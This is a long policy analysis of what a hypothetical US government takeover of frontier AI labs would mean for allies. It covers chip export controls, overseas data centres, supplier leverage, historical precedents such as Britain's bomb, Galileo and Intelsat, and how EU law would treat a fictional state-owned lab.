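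The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-based companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some chips also seem to have travelled on to China. According to Epoch AI, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion.

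The replacement came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, and took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that it would stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main changes:

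- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.
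- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removes its export control on model weights, five months after the department had used other powers to cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

A British or Japanese company can still buy chips for its own use at home without a licence, but the rule also restricts what it can do with chips it already owns. If a data centre in Osaka starts renting enough compute to a Chinese company, it needs American permission, even if it bought the chips before the rule existed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls this new regulatory ground, because earlier controls concerned the physical shipment of chips.

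The rule favours American companies in the five countries to which chip exports now need a licence. Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Singapore if the exporter reports the shipment, while a German competitor has to apply for a licence. A state-owned American developer would presumably get the same exemption. The rule also affects at least one close partner that was not its main target, Israel. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers based there cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of authorization that let factories ship their advanced chips freely, and will face immediate disruption unless they already have the other.

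Strict export rules do not require a takeover, since they existed while the labs were private. But a takeover would create a conflict of interest. The officials deciding whether a Brazilian company could have 20,000 chips would work for a government that wanted the same chips for its own project. Nvidia would still want to sell abroad and would probably lobby for looser rules, unless the government took over Nvidia as well.

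### A state-run data centre on allied soil

Labs also rent or plan data centres abroad, and a takeover could turn these sites into US government facilities. If the government bought a lab's shares, the lab's leases would normally continue because the tenant would legally be the same company, though some contracts let the landlord cancel after a change of control. To transfer a lease to one of its agencies, the government would usually need the landlord's consent.

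In December 2025, OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC signed a preliminary agreement to develop a large AI data centre at Eastern Creek, in western Sydney. If OpenAI trained models there and the US government then took over OpenAI, the Australian government could attach conditions to any expansion of the site. Australian law treats a company as a foreign government investor once a single foreign government owns 20% of it. Such investors generally need approval to buy land or start a business in Australia, even for deals small enough that a private American company would not need it.

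| Part of the site | Who would control it | What the other government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Building and electricity | NextDC and the power companies, under Australian law | Washington could stop using the site |
| Chips | Their owner, probably the lab or a cloud company | Canberra could stop anyone from removing them; Washington could refuse to license replacements |
| Weights and software | The US government | Canberra could cut the power, but could not run the model |
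| What to train | The US government | Canberra could ask for inspections as a condition of approval |

Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in TIME's *Research Finds Global Divide in AI Chip Ownership* that a country can enforce its rules on AI infrastructure within its territory. His argument is a good one for private companies, which have to pay fines and want to keep their customers. But an Australian regulator who tried to search a US government facility would start a diplomatic dispute and might face a claim of state immunity, the principle that one country's courts generally do not judge another country. Australian law makes an exception for commercial transactions, which would probably cover a dispute over an unpaid electricity bill but might not cover a classified training run.

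The two governments would probably want a treaty to settle such questions. One precedent is Pine Gap, a satellite intelligence station near Alice Springs that they run jointly under a 1966 agreement. Australia's policy is that the station operates with its "full knowledge and concurrence". Australian ministers have said that concurrence means approving a capability's presence in Australia, but not every task it performs. Under the same terms, the Australian government would know that Eastern Creek trained models for the American armed forces, but could not veto a particular model. It would also have to accept that the site could become a target in a war between the United States and China.

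### Moving training back to America

If the US government took over the labs to prevent theft, it might not want to train its best models abroad. Its own police could guard a site in Texas, and its own courts could punish anyone who stole from it. Allied governments would then lose the investment and, more importantly, some influence, because a lab with an expensive training site in Sydney has a reason to stay on good terms with the Australian government.

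Allies would probably not lose all their American-owned compute. Training can happen almost anywhere, but a company that serves European users has reasons to keep chips in Europe, including faster responses and local data laws. The US government would therefore probably bring training home first. If it lacked the electricity to run the extra chips at home, foreign sites would remain attractive despite the risk of spying, and allies with spare power could ask for something in return.

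### What supplier states could withhold

The United States cannot currently make the best AI chips without its allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor; the third large producer, Micron, is American. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks memory, advanced packaging and processor wafers separately because any of them can limit the supply of finished chips.

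| Supplier | Effect of stopping deliveries to the American project | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Slow: existing machines keep working, though they need servicing, and most are in Asia | A ban would hurt Taiwanese and Korean factories first |
| Taiwan | Fast: the supply of new AI chips would mostly stop within months | Taiwan needs American arms, and perhaps American forces, against China |
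| South Korea | Fast: there would be too little memory to finish many of the chips | The country relies on American troops and nuclear protection |

Withholding chips can put pressure on a government. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and within weeks carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China had begun to allow some exports. The case is a close parallel, since one state took control of a technology company and another responded by cutting off supplies. But China does not depend on the Netherlands for its defence or for much of the technology in its factories.

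America's foreign chip suppliers depend on American parts and software. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, and Taiwanese and Korean factories rely on American equipment and design software. Washington has used this dependence before. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended American export law to more goods made outside the United States and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Such rules can forbid a foreign company to sell to China but cannot force it to sell to the United States. If suppliers boycotted the United States, Washington could retaliate by withholding the parts and software they need.

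A boycott would also be very expensive for the suppliers, whose largest AI customers are American, and it would give Washington another reason to build chip factories at home. TSMC already makes some chips in Arizona, though replacing its Taiwanese factories would take many years. Taiwan could do the most damage with a boycott, but for these reasons it is probably the least able to threaten one.

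Supplier states could more plausibly use their position in private negotiations than in public threats. They could ask for a guaranteed share of chips or an exemption from new export rules in return for reserving factory capacity. These negotiations could take place within Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that CNAS sees as having a vital role in coordinating allied supply chains.

A takeover would raise the stakes of this bargaining. TSMC can delay an American company's order for commercial reasons, but delaying a US national project's order would look like a decision by Taiwan's government. The project might also be so urgent that Washington would pay a high price or threaten severe retaliation to avoid a three-month delay.

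## How excluded allies respond

An ally that loses access to American models or chips, or fears that it will, has four main options. It can build an independent system, alone or with other countries. It can bargain for a share in the American one. It can switch suppliers, which at present mostly means running an open-weight model from China or Europe. Or it can push for international rules that bind the countries with the best AI. Governments often try several of these at once, and some start building mainly to get a better deal.

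| Response | When it is feasible | What the ally would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Build | It can afford the chips, attract skilled researchers and finish before the delay does lasting harm | Independence from American chip designers, at least at first |
| Bargain | It has something Washington wants, and American law allows sharing | Certainty that the next president will keep the deal |
| Change supplier | Another model is good enough for the job, and the ally trusts it and has the hardware to run it | The newest capabilities |
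| Organize rules | The United States and China agree, or enough other countries join to make staying out costly | A model of its own |

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but could not afford to build one during the war. In 1943 it merged its project with the American one, and in 1944 President Roosevelt signed a paper promising that cooperation would continue after the war. He died the following April, and the paper did not bind his successor. American officials could not find their copy, which someone had apparently misfiled. When the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended technical cooperation, British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

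In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. The American withdrawal from nuclear cooperation was one reason, but the ministers also feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would cease to be a great power. Many British officials had wanted an independent bomb since the war, so Britain might have built one even if the Americans had kept their promise to cooperate.

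Britain negotiated with the United States while building its own bomb. In 1948 it let the Americans have uranium ore from a shared stockpile and gave up its right to be consulted before they used the bomb, but got only limited technical information in return. A year later the United States offered to set aside American bombs for British use if Britain cut back its own programme. The British government thought that a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon, and asked for better terms. Several powerful American officials and senators objected. In February 1950 the British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working on the American bomb with the British team, and the talks collapsed.

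Britain's first atomic bomb test, in October 1952, impressed Washington only briefly. The United States tested a hydrogen device a month later, and the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy saw little to gain from sharing. Congress relaxed the restrictions on sharing somewhat in 1954, but full cooperation returned only with the July 1958 agreement, eight months after Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test.

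The dates suggest that Sputnik helped Britain win the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement at least as much as the British hydrogen bomb, which often gets the credit. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower six days later to propose pooling their countries' resources, and was in Washington for talks by 25 October. Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November. Eisenhower had also thought since 1953 that the 1946 McMahon Act, which restricted nuclear sharing, was a disgrace. Britain's scientists made it a useful partner, but sharing became politically possible because the American public was frightened.

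### Galileo and GPS

Britain built its own atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons research with it. Europe built a satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the US military offered GPS to everyone for free.

Until May 2000 the US military deliberately added small errors to the civilian GPS signal, a practice known as selective availability. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American forces and approved allies had keys that removed the errors. When President Clinton ended the practice, typical errors fell to between 10 and 20 metres. But the military could still block the civilian signal in a war zone, and European governments had no legal right to the service.

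In 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a civilian-run satellite navigation system independent of the American GPS, and European governments released the money to develop it in March 2002. They also wanted European companies to sell more satellites and receivers. American officials argued that Europe was paying to duplicate a free service. Their more serious objection was that Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so in a war the United States could not have jammed Galileo without jamming its own forces. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to NATO defence ministers about this in December 2001.

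The United States and Europe settled the dispute in June 2004, before Europe had launched any Galileo satellites. Europe changed its signals so that either side could jam the other's in a war zone without losing its own military service. The United States accepted Galileo, and both agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, which is why an ordinary phone can now use GPS and Galileo together.

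| | Britain and the bomb | Europe and Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| What the Americans offered beforehand | Almost nothing; in 1949, bombs in return for a smaller British programme | A free signal that they could degrade or block |
| Cost | About £100 million by the end of 1951, or around £3 billion today | More than €10 billion by 2020, roughly three times the first estimates |
| Time from decision to working system | Under six years | Nearly 15 years |
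| Time from decision to American agreement | Over 11 years | Just over two years |
| Bargaining result | Weapon designs and nuclear materials, but lasting reliance on American missiles | American acceptance and compatible signals, after Europe changed its design |

Europe got its agreement much faster than Britain did because Galileo would have interfered with American military operations, and changing its signals was an easy fix. Britain's bomb caused Washington no such problem, so Britain had to wait until the Americans wanted its help.

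An allied AI project would probably be more like Britain's atomic bomb project. A European model seven months behind would not stop American models from working, but it could give Washington a different reason to negotiate if it was dangerous and badly guarded. American officials might then offer access to a better model in return for closing the project or improving its security, much as they offered Britain bombs in 1949.

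It is harder to show that Galileo led the United States to improve GPS for civilian users. Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, two years before Europe committed money to Galileo, and a 1996 American policy had already promised to end it within a decade. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. Competition from Galileo may have contributed to that decision, but civilian users in America also wanted the feature removed.

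### A multinational developer

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "AI bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with substantial talent, data and compute that are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. They would share the cost of training, and each would pay for its own use afterwards. Sharing the training cost makes economic sense because it stays the same however many people use the model.

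The proposal projects these costs for the leading developer:

| Year | Largest training run | Largest compute cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These are the costs of one training run and one cluster, not annual budgets, and they exclude researchers' pay. They are also projected from past growth rates alone. The paper acknowledges that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026, several times the paper's own figure.

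Even so, a large country could afford the 2028 cluster, which would cost about 0.4% of Germany's annual output. But if the cost kept rising 1.9-fold each year, the rate used in the projection, a leading cluster in 2030 would cost about $74 billion. That is around 1.5% of Germany's annual output, but only about 0.35% of the combined output of Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Canada and South Korea. Pooling their money would therefore let these countries keep building leading clusters for longer, though not indefinitely.

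For hardware, the paper's plan relies on existing European supercomputers and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, part of EU commitments worth over €20 billion. If each chip were equal to an H100, 500,000 of them would be about 3% of the world total that Stanford HAI reported in 2026, and that total is growing quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic alone raised more than three times the amount the EU had committed. The partnership would also have to buy American-designed chips, so the US government could block it from the start unless the members used their own leverage over the chip supply.

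The paper's claim about talent is weaker than it looks. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes people who left those countries long ago and now work at American labs. The partnership would have to persuade them to return. A takeover could help if American security officials removed foreign staff from the labs. Several of Britain's bomb designers had learned bomb design at Los Alamos.

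Under the proposal, the founding countries would decide membership and voting rules. It suggests a few central laboratories, contributions in money or in kind, and licences that either go to every member or depend on what each has contributed. Governments would oversee appointed managers without approving each decision. These aims are sensible, but the hardest disputes would be about the details. If France wanted to use the model for its armed forces and another member wanted to forbid military use, a partnership that needed unanimity could spend months on the dispute while frontier AI advanced.

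Abecassis and colleagues, who advocate the partnership, also compare it with importing closed models, adopting open ones and supporting national companies. They rate it favourably on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. Their most persuasive point is that the work would be useful even if it never reached the frontier, because members would gain trained researchers, data and computing centres. But they concede that only a model competitive with the frontier would end the members' dependence on other countries.

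### A share in an American project

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that it could be more legitimate and secure, and less threatening to rivals, than a project run by one country or by the big technology companies. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give allies a strong reason to join. He expects the institutions he describes to take years or even decades to build.

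The obvious precedent for shared rights is Intelsat, an international organization that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 under temporary rules that gave members votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, managed the satellites and held 61% of the votes for the United States. Britain had 8.4% and France 6.1%. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5%, so Comsat could veto them but needed at least two partners to pass them.

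European governments disliked these terms but accepted them partly because the founding agreement required a renegotiation. Under the permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, a country's share depended on how much it used the network, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members regardless of their shares, so the United States could lose a vote if nearly everyone else opposed it. Comsat also gave up managing the network during the 1970s.

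An international AI consortium might initially give the United States a 61% share, set a date for agreeing new terms, and require a vote before any member could lose service. Allies would probably care more about the voting rule than about their share of the profits. A Dutch pension fund can already buy Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq, but those shares give the Netherlands no right to use Mythos.

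The Intelsat satellite network was worth little to the United States unless other countries joined, because international calls need a connection at both ends. An American AI model works without foreign members, so allies would have to offer something else in return for access, such as electricity, money, chipmaking equipment or skill in testing models. Allies might also demand a copy of the model's weights, whereas Intelsat's members could use a satellite without learning how to build one.

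A takeover would make such a partnership easier to create in one way, because a single American owner could admit allies to all the labs at once. But a government that took over the labs to keep secrets would be reluctant to open them to a dozen other governments. Belfield's plan would be much easier to carry out if allies joined at the start, before Washington wrote secrecy rules like those of 1946.

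Sharing on restrictive terms may not satisfy allies either. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. French officials cited this restriction as a reason to build a European rocket, and the result, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

### Chinese and European substitutes

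Changing suppliers is the cheapest and fastest response. An ally's hospital or bank could download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips within days, and nobody else could switch off its copy.

Excluded allies that switch to Chinese or European models would lose some quality. The British AI Security Institute estimates that the best Chinese models trail the frontier by about four to seven months. Estimates from 2025 varied. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months in one part of their proposal, but in another they accept that some open models nearly matched closed ones in certain abilities with a lag of only three months. European models, such as those of the French company Mistral, have generally been weaker, though there is little good evidence on how far they lag.

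Whether a half-year lag matters depends on the task. A bank that uses a model to summarize contracts might hardly notice the lag. A cyber defence agency might be more exposed, because attackers with newer models could find flaws that its own model missed. But according to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could already write the attack demonstration that prompted the June order, so a Chinese substitute was good enough for both defenders and attackers on that task.

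Substitutes also depend on another government's permission. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press to end open releases once the models become dangerous enough. If an American takeover led Beijing to treat its own best models as state secrets, allies would get no new versions. They would also have to worry that a Chinese developer might have trained a model to do something harmful in rare circumstances, which ordinary testing could miss. Some governments already restrict Chinese AI services for such reasons. A European model would be easier to trust, but a company like Mistral would need far more compute to replace American suppliers at the frontier.

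No public figures seem to exist on how many foreign customers changed supplier after the June order. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI", but this does not show that customers left. The ban was short and other American models stayed available, so many companies could have waited, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did. More cautious customers may have added a second supplier without leaving the first, which would not appear as a loss in Anthropic's accounts.

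### The British plan for the G20

Britain is now trying to organize international rules. It takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. The G20's members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, which together produce 85% of the world's output, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* (2025).

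Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations on 22 September that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted a single set of global standards to ensure "the transparency and access we need", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. He modelled his approach on the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to apply at home.

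Burnham was bargaining for a share at the same time. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* describes an arrangement between a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office to deliver compatible military systems faster.

On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee more detail. He hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" when they meet in his home region on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out his four principles: people should be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology.

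None of the principles would oblige Washington to keep selling models to anyone. Independent assessment might help Britain's AI Security Institute regain early access to Anthropic's newest models, but an Estonian company that lost access to Fable would gain nothing. The plan seems to be driven more by fear of AI than by fear of exclusion. Burnham cited a letter from the institute, which believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also mentioned a cyberattack, apparently aided by AI tools, that had just disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry.

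The plan needs American and Chinese consent, and the American government has been pushing the G20 in another direction. In September 2026 every member endorsed non-binding American guidelines called the Carolina Principles, which ask governments not to create new regulators for AI. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the leaders were due to adopt them formally at their December summit in Florida, where Burnham receives the presidency. The plan could coexist with these principles, since existing bodies could do the independent checking. But Trump has said publicly that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

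Time is another problem. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world cannot wait until November 2027. Yet detailed talks are expected to begin only in 2027, according to enikos.gr's summary of a Politico investigation. Some British officials want to start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, and leave a formal agreement on regulation until later. One person involved spoke of building "a coalition of the willing". Others were less hopeful, including a Labour MP who called the British approach a mess and doubted that Beijing or Washington knew what Britain wanted.

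Britain has expertise to offer. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the annual budget of the American testing centre at about $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's. The institute could therefore write much of the first draft of any standards, and first drafts often have a lasting influence on the final text.

An American takeover would make the compact harder to agree on. The principles mostly put duties on developers, and a government can fairly easily accept outside inspection of a private company. If the US government owned the labs, Burnham would be asking it to let foreigners inspect a national security programme, which is closer to arms control.

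### How many new racers to expect

Some opponents of nationalization warn that each excluded ally could become another competitor. Britain's bomb, Galileo and Ariane all seem to support this warning, as does China's BeiDou system. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but Europe denied it access to the encrypted service, and China later expanded BeiDou to cover the whole world.

Britain and France are well-known cases because they built their own nuclear weapons, but none of the other 12 NATO allies the United States had in 1958 ever did. Canada had been a partner in the wartime nuclear project and, like Britain, lost American cooperation in 1946, yet it never built a bomb. Most allies relied on American protection, and the United States pressured several countries that considered developing their own weapons.

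Britain later found that building its own satellite navigation system was too expensive, even for a fairly rich country. After it voted to leave the EU, the EU excluded it from Galileo's secure military work. In 2018, the British government announced that it would study an independent system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. It abandoned the plan in 2020.

A frontier AI project would cost much more than Galileo, which took about 0.004% of the EU's annual output on average over two decades. A $20.6 billion cluster, only one part of such a project, would take about 0.1% of a year's output, some 25 times as large a share. The same cluster would cost over 40% of Estonia's annual output. Estonia could contribute to a joint project or buy from somebody else's, but it could not realistically compete on its own.

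Exclusion would therefore most likely lead to one additional serious project, perhaps two, while most allies would keep buying AI from someone else. Even one more project could make disaster more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with the values used earlier for two hostile national projects, adding a third equally capable and equally hostile team would raise the probability of disaster from 37.5% to about 58%. That overstates the danger from an allied project, which would start well behind and would probably not regard an American success as a catastrophe. It would have less reason to cut corners, unless its members believed that only finishing first would protect them.

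A complete and lasting cut-off would make that belief much more common. An ally that can still buy last year's American model has little reason to spend billions on building something similar. Europe did build Galileo despite having free access to GPS, but it could easily afford to. The price of building frontier AI would discourage most governments as long as Washington left them a tolerable alternative.

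## Selling and regulating a state-owned developer's models abroad

Few US allies can afford to build frontier AI, so if the US government nationalized the country's developers, many allied companies and ministries would have to decide whether to buy AI from Washington. Washington might withhold its models, but it might also be eager to sell them. If it did try to sell them, the obstacles would be European law and customers' distrust of a supplier owned by a foreign state.

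Suppose the US government buys all the shares in a fictional lab, Columbia, but keeps it as a separate company. Columbia sells its best model over the internet to a Dutch insurer and thousands of other European businesses, and bids for a €300 million contract with Portugal's health ministry. The Pentagon uses the same model. Some European rules would apply to Columbia because of who owns it, others would apply because of who gives it money or instructions, and many would apply even if it were privately owned.

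### Whether the AI Act applies

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market. Under the definition reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a provider can be a company, a public authority or any other body, even one based outside the EU, and can charge for the model or give it away. Columbia would therefore be a provider whether the US government owned all of it, 5% of it or none.

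Columbia would have to:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give the documents on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties
- tell businesses that build the model into their own products what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data
- appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

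More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Frontier models exceed this threshold. Columbia would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

The Pentagon's use of the model would not free Columbia from these duties. The Act exempts AI systems only if their sale or use is "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's introductory text, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, whether the body involved is public or private.

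| What Columbia does | Whether the Act applies |
|---|---|
| Sells the model to the Dutch insurer | Yes |
| Sells it to the Portuguese health ministry | Yes |
| Sells an army a targeting system with no other use | No |
| Sells the same system to the insurer and the army | Yes, though the army's own use of it stays outside the Act |
| Trains a model in America and does not release it | No |

Every answer would be the same if Columbia were private. One exemption is specific to foreign public authorities, but it covers police and judicial cooperation with the EU under an international agreement, so it doesn't apply to selling a model to an insurer.

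The limits of the security exemption are less clear than they appear in the table. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, notes that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes ordinary policing and is not exempt. If Portugal's intelligence service and its border police shared a system, lawyers could dispute whether the Act covered it.

### Suing a foreign government's company

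If an error in Columbia's model cost the Dutch insurer €5 million, the insurer might sue in the Netherlands. State immunity could block the suit, but most countries make an exception when a state acts as a trader. A 2004 United Nations convention sets out this approach. It has not taken effect because too few countries have ratified it, and the United States has not signed it, but courts often treat parts of it as reflecting customary law. According to the summary in UNHCR's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property*, a state's agencies share its immunity only when they exercise its sovereign authority, and the state cannot claim immunity for commercial transactions.

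Under the convention, judges look mainly at the nature of a transaction and consider its purpose only in some cases, so it may not help Columbia to argue that its sales pay for a national security project. In 1963 Germany's constitutional court found that international law did not stop a company from suing Iran over an unpaid bill for repairing the heating at its embassy. Although an embassy serves a governmental purpose, hiring someone to repair its heating is an ordinary commercial transaction, and selling a model to an insurer is at least as commercial.

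The insurer would have a much weaker case if the Pentagon had used the model to break into its network. Espionage and military operations are typical sovereign acts, so the United States would probably be immune whether or not it owned the lab.

Collecting the money might also be harder than winning the case, because courts generally cannot seize a foreign state's property unless the state uses it for commerce. They could probably take money that European customers owed Columbia, but not the bank account of an American embassy.

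### Inspecting and fining it

Regulators need information that only the lab has and that its government might forbid it to share. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from Columbia, test the model, ask for source code, and call for the model to be changed or withdrawn. If Columbia refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

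State ownership would not remove these powers, but the lab's legal form could weaken them. If Columbia sold €40 billion of services a year, the largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion. If the US government ran it as an office of the Commerce Department, with money from Congress and hardly any sales, the limit might be €15 million. The EU's founding treaties also make the Commission's fines enforceable through national courts only against "persons other than States". A state-owned company is a separate legal person, but a government office is part of the state. The AI Act has special rules for fining EU institutions and lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies, but it has no special rules for a foreign government's public bodies.

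The EU has fined a company owned mostly by a foreign state before. In 2010 the European Commission fined Singapore Airlines' cargo business €74.8 million for fixing prices, although Singapore's state investment company owned most of the airline. An EU court annulled the decision on procedural grounds, and the Commission imposed the fine again in 2017.

Foreign regulators can find it harder to get information from a state-owned company. The European Commission opened a formal competition case against Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, in September 2012. A week later, President Putin signed a decree that barred strategic companies from giving information to foreign regulators without the government's permission. The case ended in 2018 with binding promises from Gazprom and no fine.

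A government can also obstruct inspections of companies it does not fully own. In 2024 the Commission searched the European offices of Nuctech, a state-linked Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for emails the company kept on servers in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over would break Chinese law, but an EU judge refused to suspend the demand.

The US government could also classify a private lab's work. It already defends private companies against the EU, as when Trump threatened trade retaliation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. But a takeover would make the government more likely to refuse to hand over the training records that the AI Act requires, because those records could become military secrets. The Commission could then try to force the model off the EU market, which would badly hurt Columbia and every European business that had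 built its products around the model.

### State money in contracts and takeovers

The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which the EU has applied since 2023, lets the Commission act when money from a non-EU government distorts competition inside the EU. Loyens & Loeff's *Key insights from the European Commission's newly published Foreign Subsidies Regulation Guidelines* explains that such subsidies are not illegal in themselves and that the Commission judges each one separately. In some situations a company must notify it in advance:

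| Columbia's plan | When it must give notice |
|---|---|
| Bid for a public contract | The contract is worth at least €250 million, and Columbia has received at least €4 million from any one non-EU government in the past three years |
| Buy a European company | The European company has EU sales of more than €500 million, and the companies involved have received at least €50 million from non-EU governments in the past three years |
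| Sell to businesses as usual | Never, but the Commission can open an investigation itself |

The figures for contracts come from Mondaq's *The European Commission's New Guidelines on the EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* and those for acquisitions from Bird & Bird's *Foreign subsidies under the microscope*. The Commission can also ask for notice of smaller deals. It can investigate any economic activity on its own initiative, according to Skadden's *Navigating the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026). These thresholds applied in early 2026 and could change after a review of the regulation, which Wolters Kluwer's *The Guidelines on the Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) notes was due by July.

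Columbia would have to give notice of its €300 million bid, and the Portuguese ministry could not award it the contract until the Commission had finished its review. A preliminary review can take 30 working days, and a full investigation normally lasts up to 110 working days, or about five months, by which time Columbia might have replaced the model.

The duty to give notice depends on money from governments, not on who owns the shares. Loans, tax breaks and even ordinary payments for goods and services count. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a private lab could easily exceed the €4 million threshold too.

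Ownership matters more when the Commission asks whether the money gave the company an unfair advantage. Banks might lend to Columbia cheaply because they expected the US government to rescue it. The Commission examined a similar advantage in 2024, when e&, a telecoms group mostly owned by the United Arab Emirates, wanted to buy most of PPF Telecom, which runs networks in central and eastern Europe. Ordinary bankruptcy law did not fully apply to e&, and the Commission treated this as an unlimited state guarantee. It approved the purchase after e& agreed to accept the ordinary bankruptcy rules and, with some exceptions, not to finance PPF's business in the EU.

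Other state-owned companies have chosen to withdraw when investigated. In early 2024 the European Commission began to investigate a bid by CRRC, a Chinese state-owned train maker, to supply trains to Bulgaria. CRRC withdrew the bid within weeks.

The Commission also weighs a subsidy's benefits against the harm to competition, which Cleary Gottlieb's *The Commission Publishes its Guidelines on the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) calls the balancing test. Columbia could argue that Portuguese patients would gain from a better model. If Columbia lost, the Commission could make it repay the subsidy, license its technology to competitors on fair terms or publish its research. A government that had taken over the lab to keep its methods secret would probably rather give up the contract than publish them.

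### When a company is a "public body"

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules define a subsidy as a financial contribution from "a government or any public body" that benefits the recipient. Money from the US Treasury to Columbia would clearly come from a government, but it is less clear whether Columbia would itself be a public body. This would matter if, for example, Columbia gave American carmakers a discount on its model and their exports to Europe injured carmakers there. If Columbia were a public body, the EU could treat the discount as a subsidy and charge an extra duty on the cars.

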